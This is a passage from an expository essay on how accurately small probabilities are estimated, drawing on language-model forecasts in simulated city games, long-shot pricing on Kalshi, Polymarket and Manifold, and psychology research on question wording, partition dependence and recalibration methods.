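Lee and colleagues chose these questions by their true probability, not by what the models had forecast, so the results don't show that language models' 1 percent forecasts are too high. Any forecaster with incomplete information will miss some of the reasons an event is unlikely, so their forecasts for the least likely events will tend to be too high even if they are calibrated overall. On the rare-event questions in a second game, FreeCiv, the average true probability was 2 percent. A simple baseline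 that used the average frequency of similar events in other games gave an average forecast of 17 percent, and the models averaged 21 percent. Most of the models' error may therefore reflect how little they knew about each game.

To test the models' calibration, researchers would instead group the questions by forecast. For example, they could average the true probabilities of all the questions to which a model gave 1 percent. They would also need to include the 826 Micropolis questions about events that never happened in 1,000 runs, which Lee and colleagues left out of the rare-event set. Each question has 1,000 runs, so a hundred forecasts of 1 percent would come with 100,000 simulated outcomes. The remaining uncertainty would come mainly from having only 15 cities.

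The same method could test forecasts of 0.1 percent. A Micropolis run of ten game years takes about a tenth of a second, so 100,000 runs from one starting point would take about three hours on a single processor core. An event with a 0.1 percent chance would happen in about 100 of those runs. This would be a good test of calibration in Micropolis, though the real world is more complicated, and models may already have learned the rules of a popular game. Lee and colleagues have released the models' raw answers, so other researchers can start with the 1 percent forecasts.

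## Do market prices get long odds right?

Simulated cities can supply thousands of rare events, but people have bet real money on far more. On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a trader thinks an event has a 5 percent chance, the contract is worth 5 cents to them on average, so they expect to gain by buying it for less or by betting against the event if the price is higher. Their trades push the price towards their estimate, so people commonly read a price of 5 cents as a 5 percent chance.

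Cheap contracts provide the largest body of data on small probabilities, because many questions have one winning answer and many losing ones. For example, a market on tomorrow's highest temperature may offer ten ranges, nine of which must lose.

In many betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes return less on average than bets on likely ones. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, and Richard Griffith described it among American horse-race bettors in 1949.

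### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. A third of the prices were 10 cents or less, and people who bought at those prices lost over 60 percent of their money on average. People who bought at prices above 50 cents made a small profit on average.

A small error in a low probability can cause a large percentage loss. In one of the paper's examples, a 5-cent contract wins 3 percent of the time, so it pays back 3 cents on average and the buyer loses an average of 40 percent. The person on the other side pays 95 cents and wins 97 percent of the time, so the same error of two percentage points gives them an average gain of only about 2 percent. An average loss of 60 percent would mean that prices were about two and a half times what they should be. That error is much smaller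 than the one in the 1977 experiments, and in the opposite direction.

Kalshi's contract terms set a minimum price of one cent, which probably accounts for part of the loss. Anyone who bets on an event with a 0.1 percent chance therefore pays at least ten times the fair price and loses at least 90 percent of the stake on average, even if every trader knows the true chance. Kalshi's documentation from November 2026 describes markets with price steps as small as a hundredth of a cent near 0 and 100 percent, which may provide better data.

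The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the errors also breaks down at the lowest prices. For contracts that an event will happen ("Yes" contracts), with everything in cents or percentage points, it is

win rate − price = −1.74 + 0.034 × price

At 5 cents this gives a win rate of 3.4 percent, close to the paper's example, but at 1 cent it gives minus 0.7 percent, which is impossible.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because every trade appears twice, once from each side, and a single contract can contribute prices from up to 11 different days. All the prices come from 12,403 events. Bürgi and colleagues allowed for these overlaps in their margins of error and still found the bias in every year, though it was weaker in 2025. The bias was also present in the most heavily traded contracts.

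### A hundred million long shots on Polymarket

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 100.7 million Polymarket purchases below 10 cents, made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have returned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until the outcome. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as the 2024 presidential election, which had a separate contract for each candidate. The average return depends on which units are weighted equally.

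| Counted equally | Average return | 95% interval | Win rate minus price (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 |
| Each dollar (all purchases pooled) | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 |

(In the last row, the final column counts each one-dollar payout equally instead of each dollar spent.)

Events with many contracts tended to have worse returns. The average contract lost 34 percent in events with more than 25 contracts, compared with 2 percent in events with one. Counting each event equally gives these large events less weight, which turns the overall loss into a gain. Buyers also spent more on events with poor returns, so the loss is largest when returns are pooled.

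The interval is wide, from −47 to +8 percent, even with 100 million purchases, partly because everyone who buys the same contract wins or loses together, and contracts in the same event are related. About 4 percent of events also attracted half the money. A winning contract bought at one cent pays a hundred times its cost, so a few surprising outcomes in popular events can change the total return a great deal.

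The effective sample size is roughly 3,500, because that many independent bets of equal size at the average price of 1.17 cents would give an equally wide interval. As calculated earlier, it takes about 9,500 independent forecasts to estimate a 1 percent rate to within a fifth of its value. The pooled loss is about a fifth, so it's not surprising that the data can't distinguish it from zero. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe dropped purchases at 2 cents or less, the interval narrowed to between −35 and −13 percent, so most of the uncertainty comes from those contracts.

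In the first row of the table, the contracts won slightly more often than their prices implied but still lost money. This can happen because the return divides each error by the price. Suppose half of all contracts cost 1 cent and win 0.5 percent of the time, while the other half cost 8 cents and win 9 percent of the time. The errors are −0.5 and +1 percentage points, which average +0.25. The returns are −50 and +12.5 percent, which average about −19 percent. The average return is more sensitive to relative errors at the lowest prices, which can be hidden in the average error.

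For probabilities around 1 percent, market prices look fairly accurate in the pooled data. Contracts bought for an average of 1.17 cents paid out about 0.94 percent of the time, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.26 percent. On average, the prices were between slightly too low and nearly double the true probability. That average could hide larger errors at particular prices that cancel out. The study's narrowest price bands are one cent wide, so it can't show whether contracts priced at a tenth of a cent win 0.1 percent of the time.

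The choice of sample also affects the results. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before their data ended, the average return per contract rose from −6 to +31 percent, though the pooled return stayed negative.

### Differences by subject and time

Bets on political long shots on Polymarket lost 16 percent when each contract was counted equally and 46 percent when the contracts were pooled. Bets on sports long shots gained 2 percent by the first method and 18 percent by the second, but the interval for the pooled figure runs from −75 to +111 percent. Bets on weather long shots lost 25 percent by the first method and gained 25 percent by the second.

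Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration on both platforms by fitting

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log odds of the price

If *a* is near zero and *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 percent, so long shots cost too much. For political contracts on Kalshi between a week and a month before the outcome, *b* was 1.83. With *a* set to zero, a 70-cent contract would win about 83 percent of the time and a 10-cent contract a little under 2 percent. For weather contracts in the last two days, *b* was below 1, so prices were too extreme. Le used only prices between 5 and 95 cents, so these results are not a direct test of 1-cent prices.

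Qiu and Qiu (*Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, 2026) found a similar reversal in markets on daily high temperatures in ten cities. Contracts at 10 cents or less were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points two days before the day's peak temperature, but slightly underpriced three to nine hours before it. They also simulated 11,924 bets against long shots, placed 30 to 48 hours ahead. The bets won 97.8 percent of the time but lost 0.13 percent of the money before fees, because each cost nearly as much as the dollar it paid when it won.

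In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Hockey prices were well calibrated between four hours and 30 minutes before the close, but in the last ten minutes, contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. The hockey data cover only ten weeks, and trades late in the same game are closely related, so a modest number of close games may explain the result.

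Moshrefi also looked at parlays, single contracts that pay only if several results all happen. If four independent results each have a 32 percent chance, the chance of all four happening is about 1 percent. Parlays cost more than the product of the separate prices, even when those prices were well calibrated, and the gap grew with the number of results. Accurate prices for the separate results therefore didn't ensure an accurate price for the combination.

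Some of the apparent bias against long shots may be a preference for betting that things will happen. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. But that preference can't fully explain the Kalshi results, because on the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted, Yes contracts above about 51 cents were slightly too cheap.

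An online analysis, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, found the same tendency on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Prices for Yes were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened, 6 points too high halfway through and 1 point too high three days before the end. However, the analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week. A market on whether something will happen by December can usually end early only if it happens, so this filter may have removed more Yes outcomes than No outcomes and made the remaining prices look too high. The analyst accepted a reader's criticism that the filters used information unavailable at the time of the forecasts.

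### Why might long shots cost too much?

Traders may misjudge the odds, since people often give unlikely events too much weight. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the Kalshi results with a model in which the average belief lies 9 percent of the way from the true probability to 50 percent. They call this bias modest, which is true for likely events, but under their formula people would on average give a 1 percent event a 5.4 percent chance and a 0.1 percent event a 4.6 percent chance. They fitted the model to price bands ten cents wide, so it is only weak evidence of what people believe about events this rare.

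Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe doubt that misjudged odds explain the lowest prices on Polymarket. Errors at those prices were at most about half a percentage point, compared with about 6 points at 35 to 40 cents. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a one-cent contract can't be overpriced by more than one point. They also observe that the usual pattern is missing in sports, which is a stronger objection.

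Some buyers may know the odds and still enjoy a small chance of a large win. The tenth of Polymarket accounts that most habitually bought long shots made 27 percent of the next month's purchases by value. They lost 22 percent, while other buyers lost 20 percent. This counts against the idea that a special group of gamblers bears most of the losses, but most buyers could still have a mild taste for long shots.

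Fees explain only a little of the loss on long shots. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 0.07 × price × (1 − price), or about a third of a cent on a 5-cent contract. That is 7 percent of the price, far less than the 60 percent loss. Long shots also lost money in Polymarket markets with no reported fee. Accepting someone else's offer, instead of posting one and waiting for a better price, can cost more than the fee. When each contract is counted equally, Polymarket buyers who accepted an offer for a long shot lost 31 percent, while those who posted their own lost 3.5 percent.

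The last explanation, tied-up capital, matters most for distant events. Betting a dollar against something nearly impossible means locking up almost the whole dollar until the market pays out. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "No" cost about 96 cents. Read as a probability, that implies a 4 percent chance of the Second Coming, but a buyer of "No" was earning only about 4.2 percent for locking up money for most of a year. Gebele and Matthes therefore treat a price as

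price = probability × discount for waiting

If savings accounts pay 4 percent a year, a trader who is certain an event won't happen will pay at most 96 cents for a "No" contract that pays $1 in one year, and at most 68 cents for one that pays $1 in ten years. The "Yes" price can therefore stay at 4 cents for the one-year contract or 32 cents for the ten-year one, as long as somebody is willing to buy it. Adjusting for this discount removed 48 to 88 percent of the tendency for nearly certain contracts to be cheaper the longer they had left to run.

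Markets can reduce this problem by paying interest on open bets, as Kalshi has done since October 2024 and Polymarket, for some markets, since September 2025. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea with AI models as traders. Extending the wait from four days to two years made prices less accurate, and interest removed about 83 percent of that loss. The loss was small to begin with, because the longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Lionel Page and Robert Clemen had found in real markets.

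Tied-up capital can't explain the Kalshi results, though. All of those prices came from the last ten days before closing, and ten days of interest at 4 percent a year is only about a tenth of a cent per dollar. On Polymarket, traders can reuse the same money across related contracts in some events. Long shots lost more in those events, when they should have lost less if tied-up capital were the cause. But those events may differ from the others in other ways.

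### Distant and fatal events

The evidence that market prices are accurate is strongest for events settled within days or weeks. In the Manifold analysis, the early prices of markets that took about a year to end were hardly more informative than the base rate. A long record of accurate prices on tomorrow's weather is therefore only weak evidence that a price on an event decades away is accurate.

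Human extinction poses a further problem, because a "Yes" contract pays only if nobody is alive to collect. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent would still have no reason to hold "Yes" to the end, and would buy it only in the hope of reselling it at a higher price. A "No" contract pays in every future where the buyer could spend the money, so its value to them depends mainly on how long they must wait. A price of 2 cents for "Yes" could therefore reflect interest rates and the hope of a quick resale, regardless of what traders believed about the risk.

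## Why do people's small probabilities change with the wording of the question?

Asking people directly how likely an event is avoids the distortions that interest rates and hopes of resale cause in market prices. But the answers depend on how the question describes the event, which alternatives it lists, and whether it asks for a percentage or odds. When the probability is small, these choices can affect the answer more than the evidence does.

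### Causes left off the list

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who had run the 1977 experiments with long odds, published a study of cars that won't start. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a tree without three of the main branches, so the causes on those branches belonged under "all other problems".

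Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those of professional mechanics who did the same task.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" plus removed branches on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
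| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

If people had allowed for the missing branches, the last two columns would match. In the first row, "other" nearly doubled when it should have risen sixfold, and the students gave most of the missing share to the branches still listed. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did somewhat better, but their figure was still half what it should have been. Only 29 mechanics took part, so their advantage over the students is uncertain.

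In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, so an incomplete list of causes can lower the estimate for the whole system. Grouping the causes differently can also change estimates. People attributed about 30 percent more failures to the same problems when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one, though adding detail within a branch made little difference.

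*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) considers three possible reasons for the students' mistake. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes count as "other", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be fairly sensible in everyday life but is dangerous in a safety analysis, where whoever drew the tree may have overlooked a cause.

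### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the theory as follows. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

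P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A), the support for A, is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the specific ways an event could happen, called unpacking, tends to raise the event's judged probability. For example, people judge "homicide" to be no more likely than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", and usually less likely. Unpacking the alternatives to an event tends to lower its judged probability.

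The formula shows how people can overestimate a small probability. Suppose 100 candidates for a job are equally plausible, and each has a support of 1. Someone judges one candidate's chances against the vague alternative "somebody else". If that phrase gets only half the combined support of the other 99 candidates, the judged probability is 1/(1 + 49.5), or about 2 percent, when it should be 1 percent. If every candidate were judged this way, the probabilities would add up to 198 percent. In general, if the alternative gets only a fraction *w* of the combined support of the possibilities it covers, the judged odds of the event are too high by a factor of 1/*w*.

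Doctors make this kind of error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
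| Lives one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The four outcomes cover every possibility, but the averages add up to 164 percent. People don't seem to exaggerate everything they are asked about, however. When medical students judged the same patient, one group gave a 78 percent chance of surviving the hospital stay and another gave a 21 percent chance of dying during it, for a total of 99 percent. Support theory predicts this, because with only two possibilities, neither is hidden inside a vague alternative.

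It is less clear how strongly the effect applies to very unlikely events. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people at Stanford to judge which of four social sciences a student was majoring in, and all but seven gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. The researchers found that *w* was lower when the evidence for the possibility in question was stronger. They modelled it as

*w* = 1 − *b* × s(A)

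where *b* is a positive constant. As the support for an event approaches zero, *w* approaches 1, so people would hardly exaggerate a truly far-fetched event. However, none of the four majors was far-fetched, so the experiment didn't test this.

Unpacking can also backfire on people who want to reassure the public. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed by listing all the ways it could leak and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may be surprised at how many things could go wrong.

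Political experts are susceptible too. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock described experts who worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, then gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 1. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were affected more, probably because they could more easily imagine how each scenario could come about. Scenario exercises are meant to stop people from overlooking surprises, but they can also make too many surprises seem likely.

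### Starting from equal shares

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2003 that the wording of a question can suggest a number even when it lists no causes. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. Someone with no information might answer one half to the first and one in seven to the second.

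Ding and Feldman (2025) summarize the original results in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. Across three pairs of questions, 49 percent of answers were exactly the equal share, such as one in seven, when the wording drew attention to all the possible outcomes. When the wording drew attention only to whether the event would happen or not, 19 percent were. The effect remained when people had some evidence. After reading part of a recommendation letter, people gave a job applicant a median chance of 40 percent under the two-way wording and 23 percent under the wording that drew attention to the other applicants.

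These were small experiments, with 20 to 74 people in each group. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and found the same effect, but weaker, in most scenarios. They found no consistent effect for one of the three original pairs of questions, or in a study where people chose between gambles. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists it as mixed.

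The tendency of a stated probability to change with how the possibilities are divided into categories is known as partition dependence. Fox and Robert Clemen suggest in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start by giving each listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* turns a similar idea into a weighted average. In a simple version, somebody whose evidence points to a probability *p* and who sees *n* categories will say

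λ/*n* + (1 − λ)*p*

where λ is the weight on equal shares.

Suppose the owners of a dam ask an engineer about the next ten years. One form offers two categories, "collapse" and "no collapse". A second lists collapse with four other outcomes, from serious damage to none, and a third lists it with nine others. If λ is 10 percent, the engineer will give the following answers for "collapse".

| Probability based on the evidence | 2 categories | 5 categories | 10 categories |
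|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The number of categories matters much more here than the evidence. With two categories, reducing the evidence-based probability a hundredfold lowers the answer only from 5.9 to 5.0 percent. (With two categories, this is the same formula that Bürgi and colleagues used to explain the prices on Kalshi.)

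The formula can't be right for everyone, because some people give probabilities far below 1 percent. People may instead average on the log odds scale. With the same weights, an engineer whose evidence points to 1 percent would then say 1.6, 1.4 or 1.3 percent, depending on the form, and one whose evidence points to 0.1 percent would say between 0.16 and 0.20 percent. The two formulas are hard to distinguish in experiments on ordinary probabilities. If the evidence points to 30 percent and there are two categories, they give 32.0 and 31.8 percent.

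### Do expertise, money or markets remove the effect?

Expertise doesn't remove these effects, since the mechanics and physicians showed them too. Koehler and colleagues add that earlier research found totals above 100 percent among professional options traders, who estimate probabilities for a living.

The evidence on incentives is weaker. In one of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments, some participants received real rewards based on their choice between a safe option and a bet on an uncertain event. When the wording suggested two possibilities, 23 percent took the bet, compared with 11 percent when it suggested many. But Ding and Feldman did not consistently reproduce the result of this gambling study.

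Markets provide a stronger test, because traders can profit from other people's mistakes. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in four studies, covering experimental markets and existing ones for economic statistics and horse races. In all four, prices fitted the theory that people's probabilities lean towards 1/*n*. The evidence from the existing markets is weaker because the researchers didn't control how those markets divided the possibilities. In a ten-horse race, for instance, a pull towards 10 percent would make long shots too expensive, but the same could happen if bettors just liked long odds. Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledge that each study might have another explanation, but argue that no other single theory explains all four.

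### Percentages or odds

The units of the answer can matter even more than the list of categories. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Fischhoff and Don MacGregor in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition die of it. Another learned how many people had the condition and estimated the number of deaths. A third estimated how many people survive for each one who dies. The fourth learned the number of deaths and estimated the number of survivors. The table converts some of their typical answers to deaths per 100,000 cases.

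| Condition | Death rate | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Asthma | 155 | 12 | 14 | 599 | 33 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |

For influenza, the first two groups' answers differed by a factor of more than 60. Each of the four formats came closest to the truth for at least one condition, so none was best overall.

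An example figure given with the question also influences people's answers. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of about 40 causes. Some first learned that car accidents killed about 50,000 people a year, and others that electrocution killed about 1,000. Both figures were accurate, but people who saw the smaller one gave lower estimates for most causes, sometimes by a factor of five. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial number anchoring.

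An even larger difference appeared in a public survey that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. People who answered in percentages gave human extinction a median chance of about 5 percent. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of the odds of other events, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

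The survey can't show whether the odds format or the examples caused the difference, because both changed at once. Separating their effects would require randomly assigning people to four groups, covering each format with and without the examples. Both causes are plausible. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that people usually see odds for lotteries and percentages for events that could easily go either way. The reader suspected that many people wanted to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" and picked whatever number seemed to express that in the format they were given. Another reader thought the examples mattered more and proposed a test pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones.

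The earlier experiments suggest that neither explanation is enough by itself. Changing the format altered the influenza estimates by a factor of about 60, and changing the example altered estimates of deaths by a factor of up to five. Multiplied together, these effects come to a factor of only about 300. But people had at least some knowledge of influenza and car accidents. They may have almost none to draw on for extinction, in which case the question itself could largely determine their answers.

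An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect the tournament's own participants less, because the experts had mostly considered the risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but a critic replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If the format changed superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of nearly a million, it would still matter more than most arguments about the risk itself.

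### Choices and experience

People generally overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. In the figures that Slovic and colleagues reproduce, participants estimated 183 deaths a year from botulism, when the actual number was about two, and 23,599 from heart disease, when it was about 738,000. They gave especially high estimates for dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide. Two newspapers the researchers examined also gave those causes far more coverage than their death tolls justified.

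Small probabilities also get too much weight when people know exactly what they are. In 1992 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles with stated probabilities. A chance *p* of winning money counted in those choices as if it were

*p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at about 0.61. A 1 percent chance therefore counts as 5.5 percent. The formula turns 0.1 percent into 1.4 percent, but that is an extrapolation, because the gambles didn't go below 1 percent. These numbers describe choices, not beliefs.

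When people learn about a risk from experience, they often make the opposite error. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues had people learn about gambles by sampling the outcomes instead of reading the probabilities, and the participants then chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. This is partly because small samples often contain no rare outcomes. After 50 draws from a gamble with a 1 percent chance of disaster, about 60 percent of people will not have seen a disaster.

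The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues cite research by Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains tended to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. Making trip after trip without an accident also persuades careless drivers that they are safe. Only about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, so wearing a seat belt on any one trip can seem pointless. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed rises to about 1 percent and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33 percent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures favored seat belts more.

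It is therefore hard to predict from the size of a risk alone whether someone will overestimate or underestimate it. A person living below a dam may overestimate the danger after reading a vivid account of a dam failure, while a neighbor who has lived there for 30 years without an incident may dismiss it.

### Can better questions help?

One common proposal is to ask for odds, since "1 in 100,000" is easier to write and compare than "0.001 percent". Odds help people express small probabilities, but don't give them the knowledge to choose the right one. The people in the 1977 experiments gave odds and were still very overconfident. The researchers gave another group a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration, and a chart for converting odds into probabilities. This reduced the share of answers given at 50 to 1 or longer from more than half to about a third. But only 83 percent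 of the answers this group still gave at those odds were correct, when at least 98 percent should have been. At 1,000 to 1, the error rate fell only from 19 to 16 percent.

Comparison with known risks has better support. In the study of causes of death, people usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest, even when their numbers were far off. People may therefore find it easier to say whether an event is more likely than a fatal lightning strike than to estimate its probability. They can still get comparisons badly wrong. In the 1977 experiments, 30 percent of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was more common.

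The known risks given as examples can also anchor people's estimates. To limit this, researchers could choose examples that range from common to extremely rare, and give different people different lists. If the estimates differ between lists, the size of the difference shows how much the examples influence them.

A third approach is to divide the possibilities in several ways and average the answers. This makes an estimate less dependent on one analyst's choice of categories, but it doesn't remove the bias. The engineer whose evidence pointed to 1 percent would answer 5.9, 2.9 and 1.9 percent, which average 3.6 percent. If the weighted-average formula were exactly right, an analyst could work backwards from the first and last of these answers to recover the 1 percent. But if the engineer answered 1.5 percent instead of 1.9 percent on the longest form, the same calculation would give 0.45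 percent. Small inconsistencies like this are common in people's answers, so the correction would be unreliable.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of comparing possibilities described in similar detail. Someone who lists six ways a dam could fail should also list the inspections, repairs and emergency measures that could prevent each failure. This avoids comparing a vivid list of dangers with the single phrase "no collapse", though nobody can be sure that two lists are equally detailed.

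Subtraction sometimes cancels the bias. Suppose an engineer's evidence gives a 95 percent chance that flood damage will stay below $20 million and a 99 percent chance that it will stay below $50 million, so the chance of damage between the two is 4 percent. Under the weighted-average formula, the engineer would say 8.6 percent if asked directly about that range, but 90.5 and 94.1 percent if asked separate yes-or-no questions about the two limits. Both of those answers include the same equal share, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves 3.6 percent. The method fails for damage above $50 million, because there is no higher limit to subtract from. The analyst can only subtract 94.1 from 100, which gives 5.9 percent for an event that has a 1 percent chance on the engineer's evidence.

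## Can errors seen at ordinary probabilities be projected down to very small ones?

An analyst who can't remove a bias by rewording the question can try recalibration, which corrects the answers afterwards using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. For example, if events that a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance happened 35 percent of the time, the analyst would read that forecaster's next "30 percent" as 35 percent. Hardly anyone has enough outcomes for forecasts of 0.1 percent to fit the curve there, so the analyst has to extend it from higher probabilities.

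### A straight line in log odds

The usual choice is a straight line in log odds, like the one Le fitted to market prices:

log odds of the corrected forecast = *a* + *b* × log odds of the stated forecast

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the forecast stays the same. A slope *b* below 1 moves forecasts towards 50 percent, which helps if the forecaster is overconfident, and a slope above 1 moves them away from it. A positive *a* raises every forecast.

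Some support for this line comes from psychology, where Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney argued in 2012 that a straight line in log odds describes how people distort probabilities and frequencies in many tasks, including perception and movement. *Probabilistic Inference* describes their line by its slope, *b*, and the probability at which people make no error. The line converts true probabilities to distorted ones. To correct the distortion, an analyst can use the reverse of this line, which is also straight and has slope 1/*b*.

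However, *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) reports that experimenters can change both the slope and the intercept, so a slope measured in one task may not apply to another. It also proposes that people's internal log odds scale has a limited range. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* develops this idea. If so, people might not distinguish between probabilities beyond the end of that range, and no straight line could recover the difference.

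Machine-learning researchers use a similar correction called Platt scaling, but the name covers two different curves. Alur and colleagues apply it to the log odds of the forecast, which gives the line above. Dai and colleagues apply it to the stated probability itself:

log odds of the corrected forecast = *B* + *A* × stated probability

Suppose an analyst chooses *A* and *B* so that this second curve leaves forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 percent unchanged. The curve then turns a stated 0.1 percent into 6 percent, because it can't go below 6 percent. The line in log odds would leave all four forecasts unchanged.

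Platt scaling can also fail at ordinary probabilities when the questions come from a different platform. Dai and colleagues fitted it to one language model's forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions. On later questions from the same platforms, it reduced the average gap between the forecasts and the share of events that happened from 11.1 to 7.9 percentage points. On questions from Kalshi, it increased the gap from 9.7 to 14.8 points.

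### Making crowd forecasts more extreme

Averages of many people's forecasts often need to be made more extreme, with a slope above 1, even when the individuals are overconfident. Jonathan Baron and colleagues explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014).

Averaged forecasts can be too close to 50 percent, partly because the probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. If one person says 0.1 percent and another says 10 percent, the ordinary average is about 5 percent, while averaging their log odds gives about 1 percent. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites 2014 research by Turner and others that found averages can inherit people's tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

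The other reason is that each person gives a less extreme probability because they know they have only part of the evidence. Suppose five people start from even odds, each sees a separate piece of evidence, and each says 60 percent. Someone who had all five pieces should multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, which gives 88 percent.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, fitted a one-parameter correction to forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The correction did better than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, worried that a slope chosen after the outcomes are known may partly fit noise. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived a slope of about 1.73 for large groups from theory rather than from outcomes.

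The analyst must also choose which probability to move the forecast away from. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that it should be the base rate, not 50 percent. In their example, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10 percent of days. With a slope of 1.73, moving an average forecast of 30 percent away from 50 percent gives 19 percent, but moving it away from the base rate gives 54 percent. They also show that making the average less extreme can be right if the experts share much of their information.

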